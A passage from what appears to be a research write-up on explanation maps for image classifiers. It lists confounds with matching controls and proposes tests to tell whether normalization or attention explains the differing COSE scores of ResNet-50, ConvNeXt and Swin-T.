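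| Stray tokens | Compare the same transformer with and without registers |
| Methods that suit one design | Test several methods on every network, and check that their maps respond to the class |
| Different use of evidence | Hide parts of the picture to measure what each network needs, after training all the networks on such pictures |
| Normalization | Compare versions of the same design with batch and layer normalization |
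| Training | Use the same data, image alterations and loss for every network, without distillation |
| Chance differences between training runs | Retrain the whole network from several random seeds |
| Different image pairs | Score all the networks on the same pairs |

Reducing all maps to the same grid throws away detail that may be correct, so the original maps need to be scored too. Filtering with a cut-off chosen to improve faithfulness may also remove small features that matter for telling two birds apart.

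Jiang and colleagues' modified networks would be a good starting point. They include ConvNeXt and Swin-T with both kinds of normalization and with reduced filters or windows. If switching to batch normalization lowered COSE in both designs, normalization would probably explain more of ResNet-50's low score than convolution does. If Swin-T still scored higher than ConvNeXt with the same normalization and training, attention would be a more likely cause.
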